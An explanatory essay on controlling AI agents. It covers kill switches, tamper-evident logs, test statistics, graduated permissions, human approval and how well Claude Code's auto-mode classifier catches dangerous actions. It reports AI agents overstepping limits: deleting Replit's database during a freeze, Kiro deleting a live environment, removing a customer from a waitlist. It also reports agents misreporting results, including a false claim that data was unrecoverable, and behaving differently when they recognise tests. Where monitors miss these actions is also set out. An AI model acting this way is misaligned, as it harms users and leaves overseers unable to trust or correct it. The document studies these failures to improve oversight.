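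An agent that can take an action can't always undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case, reported by ABC News on 10 August, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it couldn't put that customer back. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had nothing to do with the agent.

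### Tasks that are dangerous to halt

Stopping an agent can do harm. Suppose the shop's agent replaces a faulty kettle by cancelling the original order and then creating a new one. If somebody stops it between the two steps, the customer has no order. Creating the new order first is safer, because an interruption then leaves her with two orders and costs the shop at most 40 dollars.

Some tasks can't be ordered so that they are safe to interrupt at every step. An agent that replaces the security rules on a server may have to remove the old ones before it can install the new ones, and a halt in between could leave the server unprotected or unreachable. For such a task, the kill switch should let the agent finish a short, defined group of steps before it stops. A control plane that fails closed creates the same danger during an outage, because it halts every agent at whatever step the agent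 has reached.

A refusal late in a task can also leave the work half done. CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies when the agent makes it, so a plan that lacks a required approval may run for a long time before CaMeL refuses the step that needed it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tools. It turns the plan into a finite-state model and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan.

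This method can also handle some rules that Schneider showed a step-by-step monitor can't enforce. In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, every security incident must end in a resolution or a referral to specialists. Their software can search a plan for paths on which that never happens. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also can't stop an outage or a kill switch from interrupting a good plan.

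### Why aircraft have something to fall back on

Aircraft and robots often can't just stop, so engineers give some of them a backup controller. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a complicated controller normally operates the machine, and it may include a neural network that nobody can fully verify. A simple monitor checks whether the machine is still in a state from which the much simpler, well-tested backup could keep it safe, and switches to the backup before that stops being true.

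The American F-16 fighter has a system of this kind to keep it from hitting the ground. If the system predicts a crash and the pilot doesn't react in time, it levels the wings, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. The designers can justify trusting it because they can measure the aircraft's height, speed and direction, and they know from physics how much room the manoeuvre needs.

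Most office agents have no equivalent. The shop cannot measure how close an email is to causing harm, and no backup controller can bring back a customer's data once it has left. The usual fallback is to do nothing, which is fine for a refund that can wait until morning but not for a recall notice.

The shop could build a fallback for its agent. If the control plane stopped the agent, simpler software could queue each new complaint for staff and send the customer a fixed message, including a warning not to use damaged electrical goods. That would have been better than the agent's advice about the cracked kettle, but the fallback would still depend on somebody or something noticing that the agent had gone wrong.

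### Enough authority for the task, and for the harm

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe another hypothetical agent, which installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clear the firewall's logs, and it does both. Least privilege would prevent this, because installing updates doesn't require permission to delete logs.

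But if the agent's job is to delete old logs, it needs the permission that the employee wants to misuse, and nobody can remove that permission without ending the job. The shop has the same problem with advice, because any agent that can write its own emails to customers can tell a customer to keep using a dangerous kettle. Least privilege removes the authority that a task doesn't need, but what remains may be enough to do serious harm.

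How much harm remains therefore depends largely on which tasks the operator gives the agent. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced guidance from two American agencies and others in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its main advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value.

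The guidance leaves each organisation to classify an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easily they can be reversed. Under a cautious reading, an agent that reads customer records, pays out money and writes to strangers probably isn't low-risk, even with a 5,000-dollar cap. The agencies recommend starting with limited access and extending it in stages, which works only if an agent's good record reliably predicts how it will behave with more authority.

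The shop could start with an agent that answers only one question, "Where is my parcel?" It would need access to the order number and the courier's tracking page, but not to the payment service or the customer table. If the software filled in the delivery date from the courier's page, the agent's worst mistake would probably be giving a customer the date for somebody else's parcel. The staff would still have to handle every report of a broken kettle.

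## Forcing evidence: what records and tests can show

Before the shop lets the parcel agent issue refunds, it needs to know how the agent has behaved so far. The fourth premise is that records and tests show this accurately. The shop can require some of this evidence, for example by keeping a complaint open until the payment service has recorded the refund. What the shop can conclude depends on the kind of evidence.

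| Evidence | Example at the shop | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of what the control plane allowed | A ledger entry permitting a 40-dollar refund on order 1187 | The request passed the rules | Whether any money moved |
| Check of what happened in the world | The payment service's own entry | How much money left, and who received it | Whether the customer was owed it |
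| Test of the work produced | A program that compares the amount in the email with the amount paid | The email meets that requirement | Anything nobody tested, such as the safety of the advice |
| Track record | 3,000 complaints without a known failure | A limit on the failure rate in those conditions | How the agent behaves in other conditions |

Vendors don't always make clear whether their logs record attempts or outcomes. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, an April 2026 post about a common standard for connecting agents to tools, says that the logs of its Agent Governance Toolkit record the "execution outcome" of each call. But the post refers readers to Microsoft's list of the toolkit's limitations, which says that the logs record attempts and not outcomes. Both can be true if "outcome" means only the tool's reply. In Microsoft's example, a web service reports success but returns out-of-date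 data, and the log records "action allowed, executed".

Microsoft was working on checks that would run after an action and mark it as succeeded, failed or unknown. The "unknown" result is useful because a payment service may process a refund and then lose its connection before replying, so the shop can't tell whether the refund went through. If the shop counts it as a failure, the agent may issue a second refund, and if it counts it as a success, the customer may get nothing. It is safer to leave the complaint open and give each refund a unique number, so the payment service ignores a repeated request.

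### How a tamper-evident log works

The ledger that Oswal and Cadeddu built is a tamper-evident log, which means that alterations leave signs that a later check can find. Let mᵢ be the content of entry i and H a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The log grows like this:

1. **Standardise.** The control plane writes the entry in one fixed format. Otherwise two programs might store the same facts differently and get different fingerprints.
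2. **Link.** It computes hᵢ = H(mᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), so each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it.
3. **Sign.** A separate key-management service signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the service. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
4. **Append.** The control plane adds the entry, its fingerprint and its signature to the end of the log.
5. **Verify.** Another program later recomputes every fingerprint and checks every signature.

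Suppose the third of five entries permits a 400-dollar refund, and a forger changes the amount to 40. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint. Replacing that fingerprint breaks the link to the fourth entry, so the forger has to recompute the third, fourth and fifth fingerprints and get new signatures for all three, which requires access to the signing service.

This assumes that nobody can find different content with the same fingerprint, or produce a valid signature without using the key.

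### Authentic, complete and true

A log entry can be false even if it is authentic and the log is complete. An entry is authentic if the control plane wrote it and nobody has changed it since, and the log is complete if nothing is missing.

Oswal and Cadeddu warn that completeness is easy to get wrong. If the shop exports Monday morning's entries, they may all pass verification even though the export omits the 4,000-dollar refund that went out that afternoon. An export therefore has to state what period it covers and whether it includes every entry from that period. If the software can't determine whether any are missing, it should mark the export as not complete. Their own software got this wrong until they fixed it.

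Links between entries also can't reveal that someone has cut off the end of the log, because the remaining entries still link correctly. Tallam's design therefore adds a periodic signed statement of the latest entry.

Cryptography cannot reveal an action that never reached the control plane. The marketing employee's newsletter agent, which used her own password, would leave no entries in the ledger. The ledger could record every decision the control plane made and still omit most of what agents did at the shop.

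Suppose a fraudster says that a working kettle arrived broken, and the agent enters "item damaged: yes" when it requests the refund. The control plane records the request exactly as it received it, so the signature on the record will still be valid years later even though the statement is false.

Old entries can also become hard to interpret. If "refund" meant only cash payments in March and included store credit from April, readers can't tell from the word alone which meaning applied to an entry. Oswal and Cadeddu keep every version of a definition unchanged and have each entry point to the version in force at the time.

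The cause of a harmful action is even harder to establish. Oswal and Cadeddu say that investigators need to know whether the model made a bad decision, someone manipulated a tool's description, or an attacker compromised a component. A ledger of decisions can't distinguish these causes by itself. Investigators would also need a record of which model, tool descriptions and software versions the agent was using, which Oswal and Cadeddu's control plane doesn't yet collect.

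### Who holds the copy

An ordinary log is good enough for finding bugs, but Oswal and Cadeddu consider it inadequate for a dispute, because the party under suspicion wrote it, stores it and displays it. If the shop asks whether the control plane blocked a refund, the vendor's dashboard provides little evidence beyond the vendor's word. They therefore argue that the shop should check exported entries outside the vendor's systems.

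They also admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history and sign it again. The operator wouldn't need to steal the key, because permission to use it is enough. The new version would pass every fingerprint and signature check.

An earlier export would reveal the rewrite, because its fingerprints wouldn't match the new ones. If the shop sends the latest signed fingerprint to its auditor every night, nobody can secretly rewrite entries made before the last fingerprint was sent, though later entries can still be rewritten. The outside copy has to exist before the dispute starts and be held by somebody the operator can't pressure into replacing it.

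Who should hold the record depends on who distrusts whom. A copy held by the shop protects the shop against its vendor but does little for a customer in a dispute with the shop, since the shop could alter or lose the copy.

The verifier needs testing too. Oswal and Cadeddu learned this from a verifier that checked nothing for fifty days. The shop could regularly give the verifier a copy with one altered entry and raise an alarm if it approves the copy.

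### When the agent reports on itself

The easiest evidence to get that a task succeeded is the agent's own report, such as "I've refunded your 40 dollars." The model writes that report the same way it writes everything else, so if it misread the order number when it issued the refund, it will probably repeat the mistake in the report.

Suppose the agent completes 90 percent of its tasks. It reports success after 98 percent of the tasks that succeed and after 60 percent of those that fail. The chance that a task succeeded, given that the agent reported success, is:

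(0.9 × 0.98) ÷ (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 94 percent

The report raises the shop's confidence only from 90 to 94 percent. Suppose instead that the payment service has a matching entry for 99 percent of successful refunds and 0.1 percent of failed ones. By the same calculation, finding an entry raises the shop's confidence to about 99.99 percent. The entry is much better evidence than the report because it hardly ever appears after a failure. That is no longer true if the agent can create or edit such entries, so the check should use a separate program with its own read-only access to the payment service.

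Few published studies measure how often agents wrongly report success. In June 2026, Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) reported a joint test of whether three agents leak sensitive data when nobody is attacking them. The test used 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and office work. Each institute built its own testing system, with language models playing the users. No agent was both correct and safe on every task, and reviewers found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did. Twelve tasks are enough to show that such mismatches occur but too few to estimate how often. The incidents METR documented, some of which involved faked results, have the same limitation.

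A reviewer who reads everything the agent wrote can still miss harm. *REDAgentBench* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about a benchmark of that name, reports that judging harm from agents' transcripts understated the actual harm by 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points. If that applied to the shop, and transcripts suggested harm in 20 percent of runs, the real figure would be roughly 28 to 32 percent. The post is a second-hand summary, and the gap at a shop could be quite different. But reading more transcripts wouldn't fix the error, because errors in one direction don't average out.

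### Tests of the finished work

The shop can test the agent's output directly. A program could check that each email has the right name, order number and amount, and block any email that gets one wrong. The email about the cracked kettle would pass because all three are correct and no test covers its dangerous advice.

Tests are more useful for software, where a program can run the code and compare the results with the right answers. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to repair the function that calculates refunds, and supplies tests for orders of 10, 40 and 75 dollars. The agent could pass by writing code that returns correct answers for those three amounts and wrong answers for all others. It could also delete a test that fails.

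The shop can prevent the deletion by keeping the tests where the agent can't change them. It can make the narrow solution much less likely by holding back some of the tests or generating new amounts for every run. A person may still reject code that passes every test, perhaps because nobody else can maintain it or because it copies customers' addresses into an error log.

If the agent writes the tests, they may be based on the same misunderstanding as its code. For example, an agent that mistakenly treats the original delivery charge as refundable will write code that refunds it and a test that checks that it was refunded. The test will pass, but this shows only that the code and the test agree.

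### What 3,000 clean tasks are worth

Suppose each task has the same independent probability p of a failure. The chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. After 3,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.1 percent. The true rate might be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone don't rule out one failure in a thousand.

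Whether a 0.1 percent failure rate is good enough depends on how many tasks there are. The shop handles 60 complaints a day, so that rate would mean a failure about every 17 days. For a retailer whose agents handle 10,000 tasks a day, it would mean ten failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the retailer would need 30,000 tasks without a failure. For one failure a year, it would need about 11 million, which is three years of its traffic. A single failure in n tasks raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

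The acceptable failure rate also depends on how much harm each failure does. If every failure is an undeserved 40-dollar refund, ten a day cost the retailer 400 dollars, which it may accept. Ten leaked customer records a day would probably be intolerable. If a harm is unacceptable even once, no realistic number of tests can show that its rate is low enough.

The software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a target associated with aircraft systems, the 3/n rule calls for three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Engineers who claim such a low rate must rely on something besides testing, such as a simple design they can analyse.

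A clean record is also weaker evidence about future tasks than it seems. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n clean tasks the chance that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean tasks, there is only about an even chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean. The retailer's agents would finish that many in about seven hours. Someone who started out more optimistic would calculate better odds, but only because of that initial optimism.

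All this assumes that the tasks are independent and that the shop notices every failure. If the 3,000 tests are 100 rewordings of each of 30 complaints, and rewording doesn't change how the agent behaves, then n is effectively 30 and the bound is 10 percent. If the tests detect only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

### When the test stops resembling the job

The 3/n rule applies to future tasks only if they resemble the ones in the test. For example, the shop might have few complaints about coffee machines in its tests because it has only just started selling them. Fraudsters are a bigger problem, because they choose their messages. If one finds wording that fools the agent, the agent may fail on the next hundred complaints, however rare that wording was in the tests.

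The agent can also change after the shop has approved it. Oswal and Cadeddu count the model, the instructions and the tool descriptions among its components, and any of these can change. A model provider might send the shop's requests to a different model even if the shop changes no code. The new model may well be better, and the old results are still some evidence about it if the two models are similar. But the formula makes no allowance for similarity, so strictly, n goes back to zero after every update.

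An agent may also behave differently because something reveals that it is being tested. Reviewers in the Singapore and Korea evaluation saw such behaviour. Even without any deception, a model might take more care because the task looks like an exam, or less care because the customers are obviously invented and nobody can be hurt.

Suppose the agent recognises 90 percent of tests and never fails those, but behaves normally in the rest. Of 3,000 clean tests, only the 300 it didn't recognise are evidence about real work, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. In general the bound is 3/(n(1 − r)), where n is the number of clean tests and r is the share of tests the agent recognises, which the shop usually doesn't know. If the agent recognises every test, the tests give no bound.

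Test software can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. *Agent Control Plane* (2025), an open-source package for governing agents, has a "shadow mode" that intercepts actions and returns simulated results, so that developers can try out an agent safely. In the package's example, the result has the status "simulated" and a note naming the mode. A developer who passes that result to the model unchanged reveals that the action was simulated.

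Mixing tests into real work makes them harder for an agent to recognise. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes adding invented cases with known answers to a small share of live traffic. The system checks which tools the agent used and in what order, but ignores its wording because that can vary harmlessly. This could catch an agent that issued a refund without checking the customer's record, but not one that gave the customer dangerous advice.

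### 0 percent against 26.67 percent

*Agent Control Plane* reports a comparison that seems to show that control planes work perfectly. Its developers compared their package with an agent that had only safety instructions in its prompt, using 60 test prompts. Fifteen asked directly for forbidden actions such as system commands, 15 contained prompt injections, 15 tried to mislead the agent about the situation, and 15 were legitimate.

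| Measure | Instructions in the prompt | Control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 26.67 percent | 0 percent |
| Legitimate requests refused | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Average length of output, in tokens (pieces of words) | 26.1 | 0.5 |

Microsoft gave the same 26.67 percent figure in its April post, for a test set with the same size and split between harmful and legitimate prompts. It said more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which fits 12 of the 45 harmful prompts. The post gives no matching figure for the control plane.

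If the rules forbid everything that the 45 harmful prompts ask for, a check that always applies its rules will refuse all 45, and any number of similar prompts. The zero result confirms that the software does what its developers wrote, which is worth confirming, but it doesn't show how often real users or attackers would ask for something harmful that the rules allow.

The baseline is harder to interpret because the package's summary of the results doesn't name the model or define a violation, and refers readers to a separate file for the method. It matters a great deal whether a violation means that the model wrote a dangerous command or that the command ran. The model matters too, because in the CaMeL tests some unprotected models were much easier to attack than others.

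The samples are also small. Even if the prompts were a random sample of real requests, which they aren't, no violations in 45 would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6 percent, and 12 in 45 with a rate anywhere from 16 to 41 percent. No mistaken refusals among 15 legitimate requests would be compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 18 percent, and a shop would soon switch off a check that refused that many honest customers. Repeating the test on the same requests wouldn't help much, because a deterministic check gives the same answer every time.

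None of the four categories covers harm from permitted actions. A request to email the customer about her kettle would count as legitimate, and allowing it would count as a success, whatever the email said. Microsoft draws a more modest conclusion from the 26.67 percent: nobody should treat instructions to a model as a security boundary. The test supports that conclusion, since even one violation would be enough to show it.

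### Authority earned by record

AWS proposes to let an agent's permissions grow as its record improves. Its design gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions, and the score decides what the agent may do:

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0 to 40 | Read and list only |
| T2 | 41 to 70 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with unusual behaviour flagged for review |
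| T4 | 91 to 100 | Full access, with review only afterwards |

Every agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. To move up, it has to keep its score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window. It moves down as soon as its safety score falls below a set floor or the system detects a prompt injection. It makes sense to demote an agent more quickly than to promote it, because one serious failure proves that it can fail, a possibility that 50 successes do little to rule out.

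Fifty actions are very few for the permissions at stake. By the 3/n rule, 50 clean actions are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6 percent. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of its actions has a 61 percent chance of completing the window without one (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The shop's agent makes about three tool calls per complaint, so it would fill the window after about 17 complaints, in well under a day.

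An agent can also score well despite doing poor work. Accuracy makes up 25 percent of the total, and the rest comes from safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. If the accuracy score is the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent with 85 percent accuracy and perfect marks elsewhere scores 96.25, which is enough for full access even though it gets roughly one task in seven wrong. The separate minimum score for safety helps only if the system counts those mistakes as unsafe, and it might count a refund to the wrong customer only as inaccurate. AWS offers its weights and tiers as a starting template that operators can change, but the post reports no deployment results that would help them choose better ones.

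A bigger difficulty is that promotion changes the job. An agent in T1 can't issue refunds, so its record doesn't show how it handles money. The evidence from T2 is better, because staff can compare the refunds the agent proposes with the ones they would have made. But in T4 nobody reviews an action until afterwards, so a mistake that a person would have caught in T2 reaches the customer.

AWS reruns its release tests whenever somebody changes the agent's instructions, configuration or tools, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. Model updates aren't on its list of triggers, although AWS gives them as one reason an agent that was accurate on Monday may fail on Tuesday. Changing the model version will trigger the tests if the operator sets it in the configuration, but the tests may not run if the provider replaces the model behind the same name.

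The shop could still demote the agent quickly but promote it much more slowly, and keep a separate record for each kind of action. Three thousand correct refunds of up to $40 would then be a reason to raise the limit to $60, but not to let the agent send a customer's data outside the shop. For an action that nobody can undo, the shop might always require a person's approval, however good the agent's record is.

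AWS already counts staff approvals and rejections in an agent's safety score. The score can't exceed 70 if staff reject 30 percent of the actions the agent proposes, but it can still reach 100 if they approve everything without reading it.

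## Operator error and human approval

The fifth premise is that people decide well on the cases the control plane refers to them. Besides approving requests, people also have to configure, instruct and watch over the agent, and a harmful mistake in any of these jobs is an operator error.

### Five kinds of mistake

| Operator error | Example at the shop | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration | Somebody enters the 40-dollar refund limit as 4000, believing the field is in cents | Trying the new limit in a test system, separate from the live one |
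| Excessive permission | The agent runs under the support manager's own account | Safe defaults, so that a new agent can do nothing until somebody grants a specific permission |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Cancel the duplicate orders" | A preview that lists the orders before the agent cancels any |
| Careless approval | An employee approves the 4,000-dollar refund after two hundred good requests | Fewer referrals, and approval by two people for large amounts |
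| Late supervision | An alarm goes off at midnight and nobody reads it until nine | A named person on call, and an automatic pause if that person doesn't respond |

Most of these measures are older than AI agents, but previews are more valuable with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent will act on an instruction that a program would reject as incomplete. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. Both users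 could have corrected the agent if they had seen a one-line preview.

Safe defaults also protect people from settings someone else wrote. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the settings file in a shared project can't switch Claude Code into either of its two least supervised modes. A developer who downloads a stranger's project therefore doesn't loosen the agent's supervision by accident.

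Late supervision is the hardest of the five to fix with software. An alarm reached OpenAI's staff two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the people on call said there was no need to stop the test.

### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a freeze on all changes was supposed to be in force. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

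Lemkin's company, SaaStr, says in its own account that the agent had direct access to live data because the development and live versions of the app shared one database. SaaStr accepts some blame for not realising this. It also says that the agent had been told repeatedly to change nothing, eleven times in capital letters.

The Stack was more sceptical. It pointed out that Lemkin never published his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, and that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built pet project. Replit's quick-start guide already described how to undo an agent's changes. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deleted database was a production database and that the deletion "should never be possible".

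Everyone agrees that the deletion happened, but they disagree about how much it mattered and who was at fault. The shared database was a misconfiguration, but it came with the platform, so it seems unfair to blame it mainly on a customer who wasn't a developer. The instruction was probably not ambiguous, if SaaStr's account is right. It failed because it was only text in a prompt. Lemkin's clearest mistake was believing what the agent told him about the backup after the deletion. He told Fortune he would now challenge such a claim.

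Replit responded by separating the two databases, and according to its documentation, a published app now gets its own production database. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data whatever made the agent delete it, which matters because the cause is unclear. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but its own report is weak evidence. Replit also promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

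### The Kiro outage

The facts are less certain for AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

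Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting.

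Amazon employees also told the newspaper that another of the company's AI tools had been involved in a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false, but The Decoder reports that Amazon also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". The two statements are consistent if something happened on an internal system, but Amazon hasn't said that it did.

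Both sides agree that the December outage happened and that the permissions were excessive. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment, so that claim comes from the newspaper's sources.

If those sources are right, "user error" and "the agent's choice" are both correct descriptions. The agent chose to delete the environment and the permissions allowed it to, so removing either cause would have prevented the outage. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The same permissions would have allowed those deletions too, but we don't know whether a human engineer would have chosen to delete the environment.

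The Financial Times also reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This is a sensible remedy for operator error, but it also suggests that the organisation was as much at fault as the engineer, since a company that depends on every role being configured correctly will eventually have an outage.

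### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Peer review helps only if the reviewer reads the request. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests when there are too many. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports over one's own judgement or other evidence, as Lemkin did when he believed the backup was useless. Sending a reviewer fewer requests reduces fatigue but doesn't address automation bias, because even a single request can mislead her if the agent's explanation sounds convincing.

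The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't automate. One of these tasks is to watch the automatic system for faults. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

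She also argued that operators lose skills they rarely use, so they are out of practice when they have to intervene. At the shop, an employee who no longer handles ordinary complaints will gradually forget what they look like and find it harder to notice an odd one among the agent's referrals.

People may know that a machine is unreliable and still not check its work. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking software. In that survey, 96 percent said they didn't trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it.

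Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent of them were harmless.

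Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely. An operator who tires of approving commands carelessly may grant excessive permission instead, which is worse.

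### A test of 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier is itself a language model rather than a fixed rule, so it sometimes makes errors. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and a later release made it the default on the rest.

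To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

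The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them was right, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Using the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of the 116 it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six.

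Testers also became less vigilant as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits Bainbridge's account, but the post doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and testers who reached fifty prompts may have differed from those who didn't.

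There are good reasons not to treat 13.6 percent as a general measure of human review. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that the test environment was harmless. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, which it wants people to leave running for longer. An independent repeat would be even more useful than the vendor's involvement.

The post also gives no false-alarm rate for these sessions, and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Blocking too much is unlikely to explain the result, though, because in Anthropic's earlier tests the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees.

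Even with these reservations, the gap is large. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. Auto mode encourages people to use agents more. Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But longer stretches of work don't necessarily contain proportionately more dangerous commands.

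Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions simply because the work is riskier.

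### Why the miss rates differ

Other tests of the classifier have produced very different results.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7 percent |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic, synthetic attacks, after improvements | Not published | 7 percent |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11 percent |
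| Anthropic, real cases from employees' sessions | 52 | 17 percent |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous instructions | 142 | 81 percent |

The 17 percent miss rate comes from just 52 actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. The classifier starts with a quick filter, which by itself missed 6.6 percent of these actions but wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags, a deliberate tradeoff that cuts false alarms to 0.4 percent but lets 17 percent of the dangerous actions through.

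Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the independent test. They gave Claude Code 128 instructions to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches, restart services or delete stored files. Each test environment contained things the user had authorised the agent to change and similar things it had to leave alone. The instructions varied in how specific they were, how many items they seemed to cover and how much damage a mistake would do. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 (81 percent) of the unsafe actions and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones.

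Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the tasks were so different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to tidy up work, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. The independent test consisted almost entirely of such cases, which the classifier had handled poorly in Anthropic's sample.

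The classifier also lacks some of the information it needs. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic also leaves out the results of earlier tool calls, because they may contain injected instructions. So if the user says "my job" and only an earlier result shows whose job it is, the classifier can't tell a correct cancellation from a wrong one.

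Another difference is that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode exempts a category of routine actions on the assumption that they are low-risk and that people can review them later. In these tasks, 51 unsafe actions took effect without a check. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have fixed this failure of complete mediation, but the failure explains only part of the gap, because the classifier also missed 70 percent of the unsafe actions it examined.

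Ji and colleagues tested only one model, once per instruction, on the version of auto mode available in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Another model labeled the actions as safe or unsafe, although a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Deleting stored files, one of the four task types, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would have been 64 percent, which is still high.

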